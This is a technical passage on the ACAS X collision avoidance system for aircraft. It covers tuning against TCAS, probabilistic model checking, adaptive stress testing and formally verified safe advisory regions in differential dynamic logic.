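$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{with the system})}{\Pr(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{without the system})}.$$

At a risk ratio of 0.05, 5 NMACs occur with the system for every 100 without it. Some of these are *unresolved*, meaning they would also have occurred without the system, and the rest are *induced*, meaning they would not have. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) shows an induced NMAC in which TCAS advised a climb and then reversed it, shortly before the intruder began to reduce its vertical speed. The aircraft passed with 59 ft of vertical separation. In the same encounter,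 ACAS X advised a climb and then strengthened it, and the separation was 430 ft.

### The 2012 comparison with TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues published their 2012 results partly in a chart and partly as percentages in the text, and the percentages do not always match the chart. The fourth column below gives the change calculated from the chart's values.

| | TCAS | ACAS X | Computed change | Printed change |
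|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, 500 ft intended separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% | −56% |
| Alerts, 1,000 ft intended separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% | −78% |
| Alerts, parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% | +38% |
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 | −46% | −47% and −54% |

The article gives the safety improvement as both 47% and 54%. The 54% is probably a slip, since 0.0480 is 54% of 0.0896. The article also reports 40% fewer alerts overall, but the reduction is at most 34% when the counts include the chart's remaining category. ACAS X still performs much better than TCAS, with roughly half the collision risk and far fewer alerts in the two situations where aircraft pass each other at a planned vertical distance.

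ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on parallel approaches. The optimization model did not include these approaches, because the aircraft fly close together on purpose and pose little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The table was computed for random motion and does not account for the neighboring aircraft staying on its own approach path, so it often rates an alert as better than no alert. Only a test with realistic approaches could expose the problem. The developers responded with the Xo variant, which applies a specially optimized table to one aircraft that the crew selects and the ordinary table to all other traffic.

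### The tuning loop

The 2012 results came after six rounds of tuning. Holland and colleagues describe nine iterations over fifteen months that prepared the logic for a flight test in August 2013. In each iteration, the team optimized a table, simulated it alongside TCAS, ranked the undesirable behaviors, and changed the costs responsible for them. If no existing cost covered a behavior, the team added one. ACAS X had to equal or beat TCAS on every metric.

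The first build in this series was already safer than TCAS, but pilots would hardly have accepted it. It reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS and told pilots to cross the intruder's altitude 54% more often. In one simulated encounter, it issued ten reversals within 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. Early builds also issued too many advisories that required a climb or descent, so the team raised the general penalty for alerts and added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates.

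By the ninth build, reversals were about two thirds lower than with TCAS, crossings 53% lower and disruptive climbs and descents 28% lower. Strengthened advisories rose by 6%, because the logic now tried a mild advisory first. The risk ratio was 1.48%, against 3.60% for TCAS. For every 10,000 NMACs that would happen with no system, ACAS X left 67 unresolved and induced 81 new ones, so more than half of the remaining NMACs were of its own making. (For TCAS, the published components are 1.62% induced and 1.90% unresolved, which do not add up to 3.60%. An unresolved share of 1.98% would fit both the total and the published improvement.)

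The specification of ACAS X thus came largely from the track record of TCAS and from experts' reactions to simulated encounters. One of the experts' criteria was that a reversal is acceptable only if the intruder maneuvered after the first alert and so created an unsafe vertical chase. This rule is clear enough to check directly, but the developers gave it to the optimizer only as a higher penalty for reversals, which makes unwanted ones rarer without ruling them out.

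The experts also examined only hundreds of the more than 100,000 encounters by hand. The team used the same encounters to tune the system and to compute its final scores. With millions of simulated cases, the team is unlikely to have fitted the costs to chance features of the sample, but if the encounter model omits some feature of real traffic, neither the tuning nor the scores account for it. A second encounter model, built for European airspace, provided a partial check.

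Tuning also brought back, as numerical costs, some of the hand-written rules that ACAS X was meant to replace. The 2011 prototype had five costs. Asmar and Kochenderfer list 17, plus a set of "online costs" that the system adds to the table's scores during flight. One of these forbids any advisory in the first three seconds of tracking an intruder. Another adds 0.05 to the score of a new advisory if the previous one ended less than ten seconds ago. Online costs let the logic account for the recent past without storing it in the state. But the optimizer computed the table without them, so the proof of optimality no longer covers the advisories that the pilot receives.

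### Errors in the model

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examined the concern that inaccuracies in the aircraft model could leave vulnerabilities in the deployed system. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a table optimized for a pilot who always responds the same way can become less safe when real pilots respond differently.

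The evaluation can have the same weakness. Holland and colleagues used the standard pilot response from the international rules for these systems. Its delays are fixed at 5 and 3 seconds, which few pilots in the Boston monitoring data matched. They therefore calculated the risk ratio of 1.48% for traffic in which every pilot complies on schedule, and they listed varied pilot models among the tests still to be done.

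In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre extends this criticism to validation studies in general, arguing that they have relied on very large sets of encounters while giving only limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. The point about pilots applies directly to the 2013 results, but the point about sensors applies less because those simulations included noise. Simulating more encounters would not help in either case, because a larger sample reduces statistical error but does not correct a wrong assumption.

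### Computing the probability of failure for every state

In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) examined the 2011 prototype with probabilistic model checking and showed how much depends on the pilot. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability of an event for every state, instead of estimating it from random runs. They had no access to the current ACAS X, so they rebuilt the model from the report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos. Their version has 4.8 million states and a pilot with random response delays.

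The calculation resembles the one that produced the table. Let $\pi_k(s)$ be the advisory that the finished table selects in state $s$ with $k$ seconds left. The probability of an NMAC is then

$$P_k(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi_k(s),s')\, P_{k-1}(s'),$$

with $P_0$ equal to 1 in an NMAC and 0 elsewhere. There is no minimum to take, because the table has already made the decisions. The same recursion works for other events once someone has written them in a suitable formal language. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou asked three questions.

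From the worst starting state, 40 seconds before closest approach, the probability of an NMAC is $6.92 \times 10^{-4}$. If the pilot always responds at once, it falls to $2.30 \times 10^{-8}$, about 30,000 times lower, so nearly all the risk in this model comes from slow responses. The program also produced likely paths to the remaining NMACs. In one, the ownship climbs steeply toward an intruder 1,000 ft above it and would pass safely through the intruder's altitude. The intruder then starts to climb too, so the table advises a descent, just as the intruder's climb begins to slacken. The aircraft end up 100 ft apart. The researchers found it encouraging that even a likely failure required such well-timed behavior from the intruder.

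The table can stay at "clear of conflict" even when the probability of an NMAC exceeds 10%. This is certain to happen at some point if both aircraft are level, within 100 ft of each other in altitude and less than about 12 seconds from closest approach. The benefit of an alert this late rarely outweighs its drawbacks. The probability of getting into such a situation is at most 0.3% from any starting state.

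The table can also switch an advisory off and then on again, even when the pilot responds at once. In one sequence it advises a climb for two seconds, returns to "clear of conflict", and a second later advises a descent. The pilot experiences a reversal, but the sequence avoids the reversal penalty. It incurs the penalty for a new alert instead, which is the same size, but the second at "clear of conflict" earns a small reward, so the total penalty is slightly lower than for a direct reversal. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest this difference as a possible cause. By 2013 the real ACAS X penalized this pattern through the online cost for restarting an advisory within ten seconds.

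Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also measured the error that the grid introduces. On a grid with half the original spacing, the 2011 table had an average NMAC probability of $4.85 \times 10^{-4}$. On a much finer grid it was $2.90 \times 10^{-4}$, and in simulations without any grid it was about $2.53 \times 10^{-4}$. The artificial randomness of a coarse grid therefore exaggerated the danger. This error is on the safe side, but they caution that nothing guarantees it will be. Estimating the probability by simulation to within 2% in either direction took 38.8 million encounters, which at this rate contain some 9,800 NMACs.

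When they recomputed the table on finer grids with the 2011 costs unchanged, the new tables alerted less and resulted in more NMACs than the old table did on the same grids. The optimizer had used its more precise forecasts to reduce alerts. The level of safety produced by a cost of 0.01 per alert therefore depends on the grid, and every change to the model may require new tuning.

They proposed to specify the desired rates instead, for example a maximum probability of an NMAC and a maximum number of alerts, and to let an algorithm search for costs that achieve them. The search moves along the Pareto front, the set of tables that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. It either finds suitable costs or proves that no costs can meet the targets. In their experiments, the search needed little more than 100 tables. A table found this way, with half the original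 grid spacing, had 20% fewer NMACs than the 2011 table in the finest test grid, at almost the same alert rate.

These results are exact for the rebuilt model, which assumes perfect sensors and a known time to closest approach. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) analyzes ACAS X itself, using a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities and no free decisions, to represent both the flight of the aircraft and the behavior of ACAS X. For every state, the researchers computed the probability of NMACs and of undesirable advisory sequences, along with the likeliest path to each. They then confirmed numerous observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. These simulations filter out failures that exist only in the simplified model, but checking its results this way cannot find failures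 that the model lacks.

### Searching for the likeliest path to an NMAC

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X 0.8.5 as a black box rather than building a simplified model, with a copy in each of two simulated aircraft. Running random encounters until enough NMACs turned up would have taken far too long, so they searched the simulation's random inputs for sequences that led to an NMAC. They call this approach adaptive stress testing.

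A simulator takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. Whoever picks the seed for each second decides what the pilots do next. The search looks for the sequence of seeds that leads to an NMAC along the most probable path, which means maximizing

$$\sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \quad \text{over all paths that end in an NMAC}.$$

The algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning that became known through computer Go. It tries many continuations and explores the branches that have scored well more often. A path that ends without an NMAC receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the aircraft came to each other, and this steers the search toward near misses. The program has no access to the internal state of ACAS X, so it returns to an earlier moment by restarting the encounter and replaying the same random seeds.

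The search found an NMAC in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it examined. Because it was designed to select unfavorable behavior, its results are useful for showing how ACAS X fails, not for estimating how often. In several NMACs, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the 5 seconds before the pilot responded, so the ownship began its climb from below the intruder and had no time left for a reversal. Fast turns made these cases worse by shortening the time to closest approach. Other NMACs occurred when a pilot accelerated hard against the advisory before complying, or suddenly climbed or dived toward an aircraft that was about to pass. Almost every failure required several of these factors together.

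With three aircraft, the search found a failure in 25% of encounters and exposed a defect in coordination. ACAS X units coordinate their directions in pairs. In rare cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X instructed all three to fly at the same vertical rate as they approached one another. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, which TCAS also has, and were working on it.

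Given the same computing time, the tree search found clearly more NMACs than random sampling. But when it finds none, it is unclear whether the encounter is safe or the search stopped too early. The simulated sensors had no noise. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts, although in reality these alerts would discourage some of the sudden maneuvers. The pilots also responded exactly on schedule, so the search could not test the slow responses that dominated the risk in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model.

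### How far an estimated rate carries

The published risk ratios vary with the test conditions. The TCAS risk ratio was 9.0% in 2012 and 3.6% in 2013, and Lee and colleagues report 0.8% from 1.5 million model encounters in which both aircraft carried a system. The corresponding figures for ACAS X are 4.8%, 1.5% and 0.28%. ACAS X improved over these years, but the TCAS figure also fell, by a factor of 11, most likely because the tests differed. The risk of ACAS X relative to TCAS varied less, at 54%, 41% and 35%. The reduction in alerts also differed between tests. ACAS X alerted 18% less often than TCAS in the 1.5 million model encounters, but 59% less often according to the summary of the 2013 replays.

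If no kind of encounter is more than $c$ times as frequent in reality as in the encounter model, the real probability of an NMAC is at most $c$ times the simulated one, provided that the simulated pilots and sensors are realistic. With $c = 10$, a simulated probability of 1 in 10,000 means a real probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If the model never generates some kind of encounter that occurs in reality, no such $c$ exists, and the simulated probability gives no bound on the real one.

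Even a correct rate is an average over many encounters, so it can hide a rare failure. In the 2011 prototype, level aircraft at nearly the same altitude and a few seconds apart are certain to have no advisory at a moment of real danger, but so few simulated encounters reach this situation that it barely affects the average. Ruling out an NMAC from a given set of positions and speeds requires an argument that covers every encounter in the set, including those that were never simulated.

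## 2014 to 2016: Proving regions where an advisory is safe

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for positions and speeds from which an ACAS X advisory provably prevents an NMAC. Its theorems concern the 16 vertical advisories of ACAS Xa, in builds run 12 and run 13, and a mathematical model of how two aircraft fly. They leave out the logic table because it defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space, too many for a prover to handle directly (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). The team instead proved where each advisory is safe and treated checking whether the table issues the advisory there as a separate task.

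Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's probabilities apply to only one table and one MDP, so each new build requires a new calculation. The safe regions can be reused across builds because they rest on an independent model of flight, and their formulas leave accelerations, climb rates and the size of the puck as symbols. A longer journal version, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues' *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), adds regions for advisories that are acceptable only because a later advisory can correct them.

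### Hybrid programs

A hybrid system combines sudden changes with continuous motion. In ACAS X, the advisory changes from one moment to the next, while positions and speeds change smoothly in between. Differential dynamic logic describes such systems as *hybrid programs*, which consist of seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | Set $x$ to the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | Set $x$ to any real number |
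| $?P$ | Go on if $P$ is true; otherwise discard this run |
| $\alpha;\beta$ | Run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |
| $\{x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q\}$ | Let $x$ change at the rate $f(x)$ for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true |

A free choice followed by a test can produce any value that passes the test. For example, $x := *;\ ?(x \le 25)$ sets $x$ to any number up to 25. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), a more recent application of the logic, follows every free choice with a test.

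*Modeling and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Hybrid Active Objects* (2019) restates the formal definition of a program as a relation between starting states and the states in which its runs can end. The formula $[\alpha]q$ means that $q$ holds at the end of every run of $\alpha$. Since the continuous motion may stop after any length of time, every moment of a flight is the end of some run. A proof that no run ends in an NMAC therefore rules out an NMAC at any time during the flight.

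Discarded runs don't count against the formula. If a test fails for every possible choice, the program has no runs beyond that point, and $[\alpha]q$ places no condition on what happens next. A model can thus satisfy a safety formula by getting stuck, so modelers have to make sure that the model can always continue.

### The ACAS X program line by line

Each advisory sets a lower or upper limit on the ownship's vertical speed. The model represents the advisory by the limit $v_{lo}$ and a sign $w$, which is +1 for a lower limit and −1 for an upper limit.

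| Advisory | $w$ | $v_{lo}$ (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +1,500 |
| Do not descend | +1 | 0 |
| Do not descend at more than 2,000 ft/min | +1 | −2,000 |
| Do not climb | −1 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −1 | −1,500 |

All 16 advisories fit this scheme. "Clear of conflict" (COC) needs separate treatment, and the proofs don't cover a newer advisory to level off between several intruders.

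The basic theorem considers a head-on encounter and a pilot who responds immediately. Let $r$ be the horizontal distance to the intruder, which becomes negative once the aircraft have passed each other, and $r_v$ the closing speed. Let $h$ be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, and $v$ the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder. The puck has radius $r_p$ and half-height $h_p$, and a complying pilot accelerates at $a_{lo}$ or more. With $L$ for the safe region, the theorem is:

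$$
\begin{aligned}
1\quad & r_p \ge 0 \wedge h_p > 0 \wedge r_v \ge 0 \wedge a_{lo} > 0 \wedge (w = -1 \vee w = 1) \wedge L(r,h,v,w,v_{lo}) \rightarrow \\
2\quad & [\,(\ (\ ?\text{true} \\
3\quad & \quad \cup\ (w := -1 \cup w := 1);\ v_{lo} := *;\ ?L(r,h,v,w,v_{lo});\ \text{advisory} := (w,v_{lo})\ ); \\
4\quad & \quad a := *; \\
5\quad & \quad \{r' = -r_v,\ h' = -v,\ v' = a\ \ \&\ \ wv \ge wv_{lo} \vee wa \ge a_{lo}\} \\
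6\quad & )^*\,]\ (|r| > r_p \vee |h| > h_p)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 is the starting condition. It constrains the signs of the constants and requires the intruder to be in the safe region of the current advisory.

Lines 2 and 3 describe the collision avoidance system. Line 2 lets it keep the current advisory. The test "true" always succeeds, so this option also keeps the program from getting stuck. The system can instead choose a new direction and any new limit, provided the intruder is in the safe region of the new advisory. These lines don't specify which safe advisory it picks, so the theorem covers every selection rule that passes the test.

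On line 4, the pilot picks any acceleration. Line 5 describes the aircraft's motion. The distance shrinks at the closing speed, and the ownship's vertical speed changes at the chosen acceleration. To comply with the condition after the "&", the ownship must already satisfy the limit or accelerate toward it at $a_{lo}$ or more. The program discards any run in which it does neither.

The star on line 6 repeats all of this as often as needed, so the pilot can change acceleration and the system can change advisories. The formula at the end means that no NMAC occurs.

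Each assumption of the airliner proof has its place in the program:

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| The system knows all positions and speeds exactly | The test on line 3 uses the true values |
| The intruder flies straight at constant speed, horizontally and vertically | Line 5 contains no acceleration by the intruder |
| The ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed | $r_v$ is constant |
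| The pilot complies | Line 5 discards every other run |

### The nominal path and the region below it

To find $L$, Jeannin and colleagues follow the least energetic pilot the model allows. After an advisory to climb, this pilot accelerates at exactly $a_{lo}$ until the vertical speed reaches $v_{lo}$, and then holds that speed. The resulting *nominal path* is a parabola followed by a straight line. If the ownship starts at height 0 with $v \le v_{lo}$, its height after $t$ seconds is

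$$
h_n(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_{lo}}{2}t^2 + vt & \text{if } t < \dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}}, \\[2ex] v_{lo}t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterward.} \end{cases}
$$

Every other compliant pilot is on this path or above it. An intruder is therefore safe if the puck, carried along the nominal path, always passes to the side of it or above it:

$$\text{for all } t \ge 0: \quad |r - r_v t| > r_p \quad \text{or} \quad h - h_n(t) < -h_p.$$

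Suppose the intruder is 16,000 ft ahead in level flight, the closing speed is 800 ft/s, and the ownship is also level. It receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s), and its pilot responds immediately at a quarter of g. As in the earlier calculation for this climb, the ownship needs 3.1 seconds and 39 ft to reach the advised rate, so from then on

$$h_n(t) = 25t - 39 \text{ ft}.$$

The aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally from 19.4 to 20.6 seconds after the advisory. The ownship is climbing throughout, so the critical moment is the start of this interval, when it is lowest. Its height is then $25 \times 19.375 - 38.9 \approx 446$ ft. Subtracting the puck's 100 ft half-height leaves 346 ft, so the intruder is in the safe region if it starts less than about that far above the ownship.

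The advisory to climb is thus safe even for an intruder 300 ft above, because the ownship passes 146 ft over it. For an intruder 400 ft above, the margin could be as small as 46 ft, which is an NMAC. An advisory to descend is safe for that intruder, since the safe region for descending mirrors the one for climbing and contains every intruder that starts higher than 346 ft *below* the ownship.

An intruder 600 ft above is also outside the safe region of the climb. On the nominal path the ownship would pass more than 100 ft below it, but the advisory requires a climb of *at least* 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who climbs at about 2,000 ft/min also complies, and would reach the intruder at almost exactly 600 ft. Since line 4 puts no upper limit on the acceleration, every intruder above the path is outside the safe region, however high it is, unless it is already behind the ownship.

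The proof that $L$ is sufficient uses it as a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every repetition of the program preserves. Line 1 requires $L$ at the start, and the test on line 3 ensures it for every new advisory. Flying also preserves $L$. A compliant ownship is never below its nominal path, and a new nominal path drawn from its current position is never below the rest of the old one. An intruder that was safely below the old path is therefore safely below the new one. Setting $t = 0$ in the definition of $L$ shows that the aircraft are not in an NMAC when $L$ holds. Since $L$ always holds, they are never in an NMAC.

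### A pilot who needs time

To model a reaction delay, the program adds a clock $d$ that counts down from $\delta$ seconds. While $d$ is positive, the compliance condition doesn't apply, and the pilot may accelerate against the advisory at up to $a_d$. The nominal path begins with this worst case. For an advisory to climb, the ownship accelerates downward at $a_d$ for $\delta$ seconds before starting the parabola toward $v_{lo}$.

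Applied to the same encounter, the formulas give these limits for the climb at 1,500 ft/min:

| Pilot | Intruder must start |
|---|---|
| Responds immediately | less than 346 ft above the ownship |
| Stays level for 5 seconds, then responds | less than 221 ft above |
| Up to g/3 downward for 5 seconds, then responds | more than 259 ft below |
| Up to g/2 downward for 5 seconds, then responds | more than 633 ft below |

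The delay alone loses 125 ft, but a pilot who is free to accelerate the wrong way can lose far more. A pilot who accelerates downward at g/3 for five seconds is descending at about 3,200 ft/min when the climb begins. The g/3 figure comes from the 2015 paper on run 13, while the journal version gives g/2 as the usual limit.

With g/3, neither climbing nor descending is provably safe if the intruder is within 259 ft of the ownship's altitude, even with nearly 20 seconds remaining. ACAS X cannot issue a stronger first advisory, because it reserves climbs and descents at 2,500 ft/min for strengthening an earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic for a pilot to accelerate at g/2 during the delay. Because the proof must cover all permitted behavior, its usefulness depends on how realistic the limits on that behavior are. Here the result depends more on $a_d$ than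 on anything ACAS X does.

The model uses the same clock to define when COC, which sets no limit on vertical speed, is safe. The system may issue COC if some advisory would still be safe after the pilot's delay plus the time until the system can issue its next advisory. With one decision per second and a 5-second pilot delay, COC is safe if some advisory is safe with a delay of 6 seconds. The system does not announce this reserve advisory to the pilot, and does not have to issue it later if another one is safe.

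### Advisories that a later one can correct

The ACAS X designers told the team that these conditions were too strict. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory such as "do not climb", which prevents the aircraft from converging faster but does not resolve the conflict by itself. If the danger persists, ACAS X issues a stronger advisory. A test that assumes the pilot will follow the first advisory forever rejects many of these mild advisories, and the designers considered these rejections false alarms.

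Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make the encounter safe. Finding such advisories requires knowing where the ownship could be when the next advisory takes effect, and this depends on an upper limit on how hard it climbs as well as a lower one.

The *two-sided region* adds a maximum acceleration $a_{up}$ and a maximum vertical speed $v_{up}$, typically g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. An ownship that already exceeds the maximum speed need not slow down, but it must not accelerate further in the advised direction. These limits give a second nominal path, flown by a pilot who follows the advisory as strongly as the limits allow. An intruder is now also safe if it stays more than 100 ft above this path whenever the aircraft are horizontally close. The region contains the intruders that are safely below the lower path and those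 that are safely above the upper one.

A *bounded-time region* guarantees safety only for the first $\varepsilon$ seconds. In the example with $\varepsilon = 5$, the aircraft get 4,000 ft closer in that time, so any intruder more than 4,500 ft away is safe for those 5 seconds under every advisory. This guarantee is almost useless alone, because the system could still lead the aircraft into a position where no advisory is safe at the sixth second. The proof also needs a slightly different invariant, which requires that after $t$ seconds of following an advisory, the aircraft be safe only for the remaining $\varepsilon - t$ seconds.

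The safeable region combines the bounded-time guarantee with an escape. For an advisory to climb, the condition is that at least one of these holds:

- The intruder stays clear of the lower path for $\varepsilon$ seconds. From the lowest position and speed the ownship can then have, the strongest climb is safe forever.
- The intruder stays clear of the upper path for $\varepsilon$ seconds. From the highest position and speed the ownship can then have, the strongest descent is safe forever.

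In the example, let the system be able to change its advisory after 5 seconds, with 2,500 ft/min as the strongest climb and descent. The pilot again responds immediately and at a quarter of g or more. After 5 seconds, the ownship is between 86 and 201 ft above its starting altitude. The formulas then sort intruders as follows:

| Intruder starts above the ownship by | Status of the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min |
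|---|---|
| Less than 346 ft | Safe |
| 346 to 568 ft | Safeable, by strengthening the climb |
| 568 to 626 ft | Fails the condition |
| 626 to 2,674 ft | Safeable, by reversing to a descent |
| More than 2,674 ft | Safe |

The gap without a guarantee shrinks from more than 2,300 ft to less than 60 ft. Most of the difference comes from the upper path. A pilot who may keep accelerating to 10,000 ft/min for the whole encounter can reach a wide range of altitudes, and a correction after 5 seconds limits that range.

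The theorem for safeable regions states that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory passes this test. But the program can no longer keep an advisory without retesting it. When the time $\varepsilon$ is up, the system must issue an advisory that passes the test, possibly the same one. If none exists, the model gets stuck and the theorem does not cover the rest of the flight. The region was built around a suitable follow-up advisory, which suggests that one always exists. Jeannin and colleagues expect this, but state that they have not formally proved it. The program for this theorem also has no pilot delay, so the results for delayed and safeable regions are separate.

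### From three dimensions to two

The proof so far assumes that the two aircraft fly straight at each other in a vertical plane. Real aircraft usually approach at an angle, but the proof also covers these encounters as long as neither aircraft turns.

Seen from the ownship, an intruder with constant relative velocity moves along a straight line. Let $n$ be the distance from the ownship to the nearest point of this line, and $s$ the intruder's distance from that point along the line. Then $n$ is constant, $s$ shrinks at the closing speed $r_v$, and by Pythagoras

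$$r^2 = s^2 + n^2.$$

The aircraft are within $r_p$ of each other exactly when $s^2 \le r_p^2 - n^2$. If $n$ is greater than 500 ft, this never happens and every advisory is safe. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with distance $s$ and a narrower puck of radius

$$s_p = \sqrt{r_p^2 - n^2}.$$

(The 2015 paper on run 13 by Jeannin and colleagues prints this formula with $r$ and $r_p$ interchanged.)

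If the intruder in the example would pass 300 ft to the side, $s_p$ is 400 ft. With $s = 16{,}000$ ft, the ownship has an extra eighth of a second to climb, and the limit rises from 346 to 349 ft. The important benefit for the proof is that only one horizontal variable changes over time, instead of two. If the aircraft keep exactly the same horizontal velocity, $r_v$ is zero and the line does not exist. In that case their horizontal distance never changes, so a pair that starts more than 500 ft apart stays more than 500 ft apart.

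The reduction works only if both aircraft fly straight. Once either aircraft turns, $n$ is no longer constant and the width of the puck changes during the encounter.

### Two formulas for one region

The definition of $L$ above contains the words "for all $t$". A computer cannot check infinitely many values of $t$ one by one, so this *implicit* form is awkward for testing the entries of a large table. The team also wrote an *explicit* form that uses only arithmetic and comparisons.

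They found it by following the edge of the puck along the nominal path. If the ownship is descending when it receives an advisory to climb, the puck first sinks, and its bottom left corner traces the boundary of the safe region. At the lowest point, the whole bottom side forms the boundary. As the ownship rises, the bottom right corner takes over, first along the parabola and then along the straight line. Each stretch has its own inequality. For the last one, it is

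$$h < \frac{v_{lo}}{r_v}(r - r_p) - \frac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} - h_p,$$

and inserting the numbers of the worked example gives 346 ft again.

If the ownship in that example were descending at 1,500 ft/min instead of flying level, it would sink 39 ft before starting to rise. An intruder between about 1,990 and 2,990 ft ahead would meet the puck at this lowest point, so the intruder would have to be more than 139 ft below the ownship to be safe. The complete explicit form for an immediate response has six such cases, some for advisories that permit a limited descent. A delayed response adds three more, and these can overlap, especially at low closing speeds.

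Mistakes are easy to make in such a list, so Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that both forms describe the same region. The explicit form can then replace the implicit one in the main theorem without a new safety proof. They had first tried to prove the explicit form safe directly and found it significantly harder. With the implicit form, they could reason about whole paths without tracking which corner of the puck matters.

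In principle, a computer can derive the explicit form by *quantifier elimination*, which turns a statement about all real numbers into an equivalent one without "for all". For example, "$t^2 + bt + c > 0$ for all $t$" is equivalent to $b^2 < 4c$. Algorithms can do this for any formula built from polynomials, but their running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For the ACAS X regions, the computation would not have finished in a reasonable time. The result would probably also have been too long to understand, whereas the handmade cases follow the geometry.

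The safety proofs also needed quantifier elimination. The prover breaks a hybrid program into smaller claims until only arithmetic is left, such as the claim that an intruder below the old nominal path is also below the new one. In the journal version, this arithmetic involved 18 variables, including positions, speeds, limits and times. The quantifier elimination algorithm could not handle the raw formulas, so the team spent most of its proof effort simplifying them by hand.

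### KeYmaera and KeYmaera X

The team used two generations of theorem prover. The 2015 papers rely on KeYmaera. For the journal version, the team moved to its successor KeYmaera X, which was still under development at the time. The preprint of the first 2015 paper by Jeannin and colleagues lists how large the KeYmaera proofs were:

| Result | Time | Steps | Variables | Prover named in the 2016 version |
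|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe region, immediate response | 76 s | 310 | 10 | KeYmaera X |
| Its explicit form is equivalent | 68 s | 749 | 13 | KeYmaera X |
| Safe region, delayed response | 215 s | 1,835 | 16 | KeYmaera |
| Its explicit form is equivalent | 181 s | 2,118 | 16 | KeYmaera |
| Reduction to two dimensions | 2 s | 17 | 8 | KeYmaera |
| Two-sided, bounded-time and safeable regions | – | – | – | KeYmaera X |

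The times are computing time and exclude the time people spent finding the proofs. The last column is not entirely certain, because the journal version also calls all its proof files KeYmaera X files.

The provers differ in how much software one has to trust. *KeYmaera X* (2015), by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, describes a prover that lets users write their own strategies for finding proofs. A faulty strategy may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the prover accept a wrong one, because a small core checks every logical step. This core has about 2,000 lines of code, according to the developers' page for KeYmaera X.

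Arithmetic is an exception to this protection. The 2016 proofs used the quantifier elimination built into Mathematica, a large commercial program, and the prover accepts its results without checking them. The Logical Systems Lab's poster *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems* therefore lists real quantifier elimination among the parts on which a proof's soundness depends. The practice is still common. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies KeYmaera X to a self-driving vehicle, uses the Wolfram Engine for the same purpose. An error in this software seems a much smaller risk than a wrong assumption about pilots, but the ACAS X proofs rely heavily on Mathematica because arithmetic was their hardest part.

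### Sufficient conditions

The theorems show that the conditions are sufficient, meaning that an advisory that meets them prevents an NMAC in the model. The conditions are not always necessary, so an advisory that doesn't meet them may still be safe.

One such case is an artifact of the boundary. Two aircraft are exactly 500 ft apart horizontally and flying away from each other, with the intruder more than 100 ft above the ownship. An advisory to climb fails the test because the intruder is directly over the edge of the puck. But to cause an NMAC, the ownship would have to climb with infinite acceleration before the horizontal distance exceeds 500 ft.

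A more important weakness of the safeable condition is that it requires a single correction, either the strongest climb or the strongest descent, that works for every path the ownship may take in the meantime. The real system chooses later, based on the path the ownship actually took. In the worked example, an intruder 600 ft above the ownship falls into the gap between 568 and 626 ft, where neither correction works for every path, so the test rejects the situation. The system could still resolve it by waiting the 5 seconds and then choosing based on the ownship's altitude. If the ownship has gained at least 120 ft, a climb at 2,500 ft/min takes it over the intruder with more than 100 ft to spare. If it has gained less, a reversal to a descent keeps it more than 100 ft below.

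These errors are conservative, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. A failure shows only that this argument for safety does not apply.

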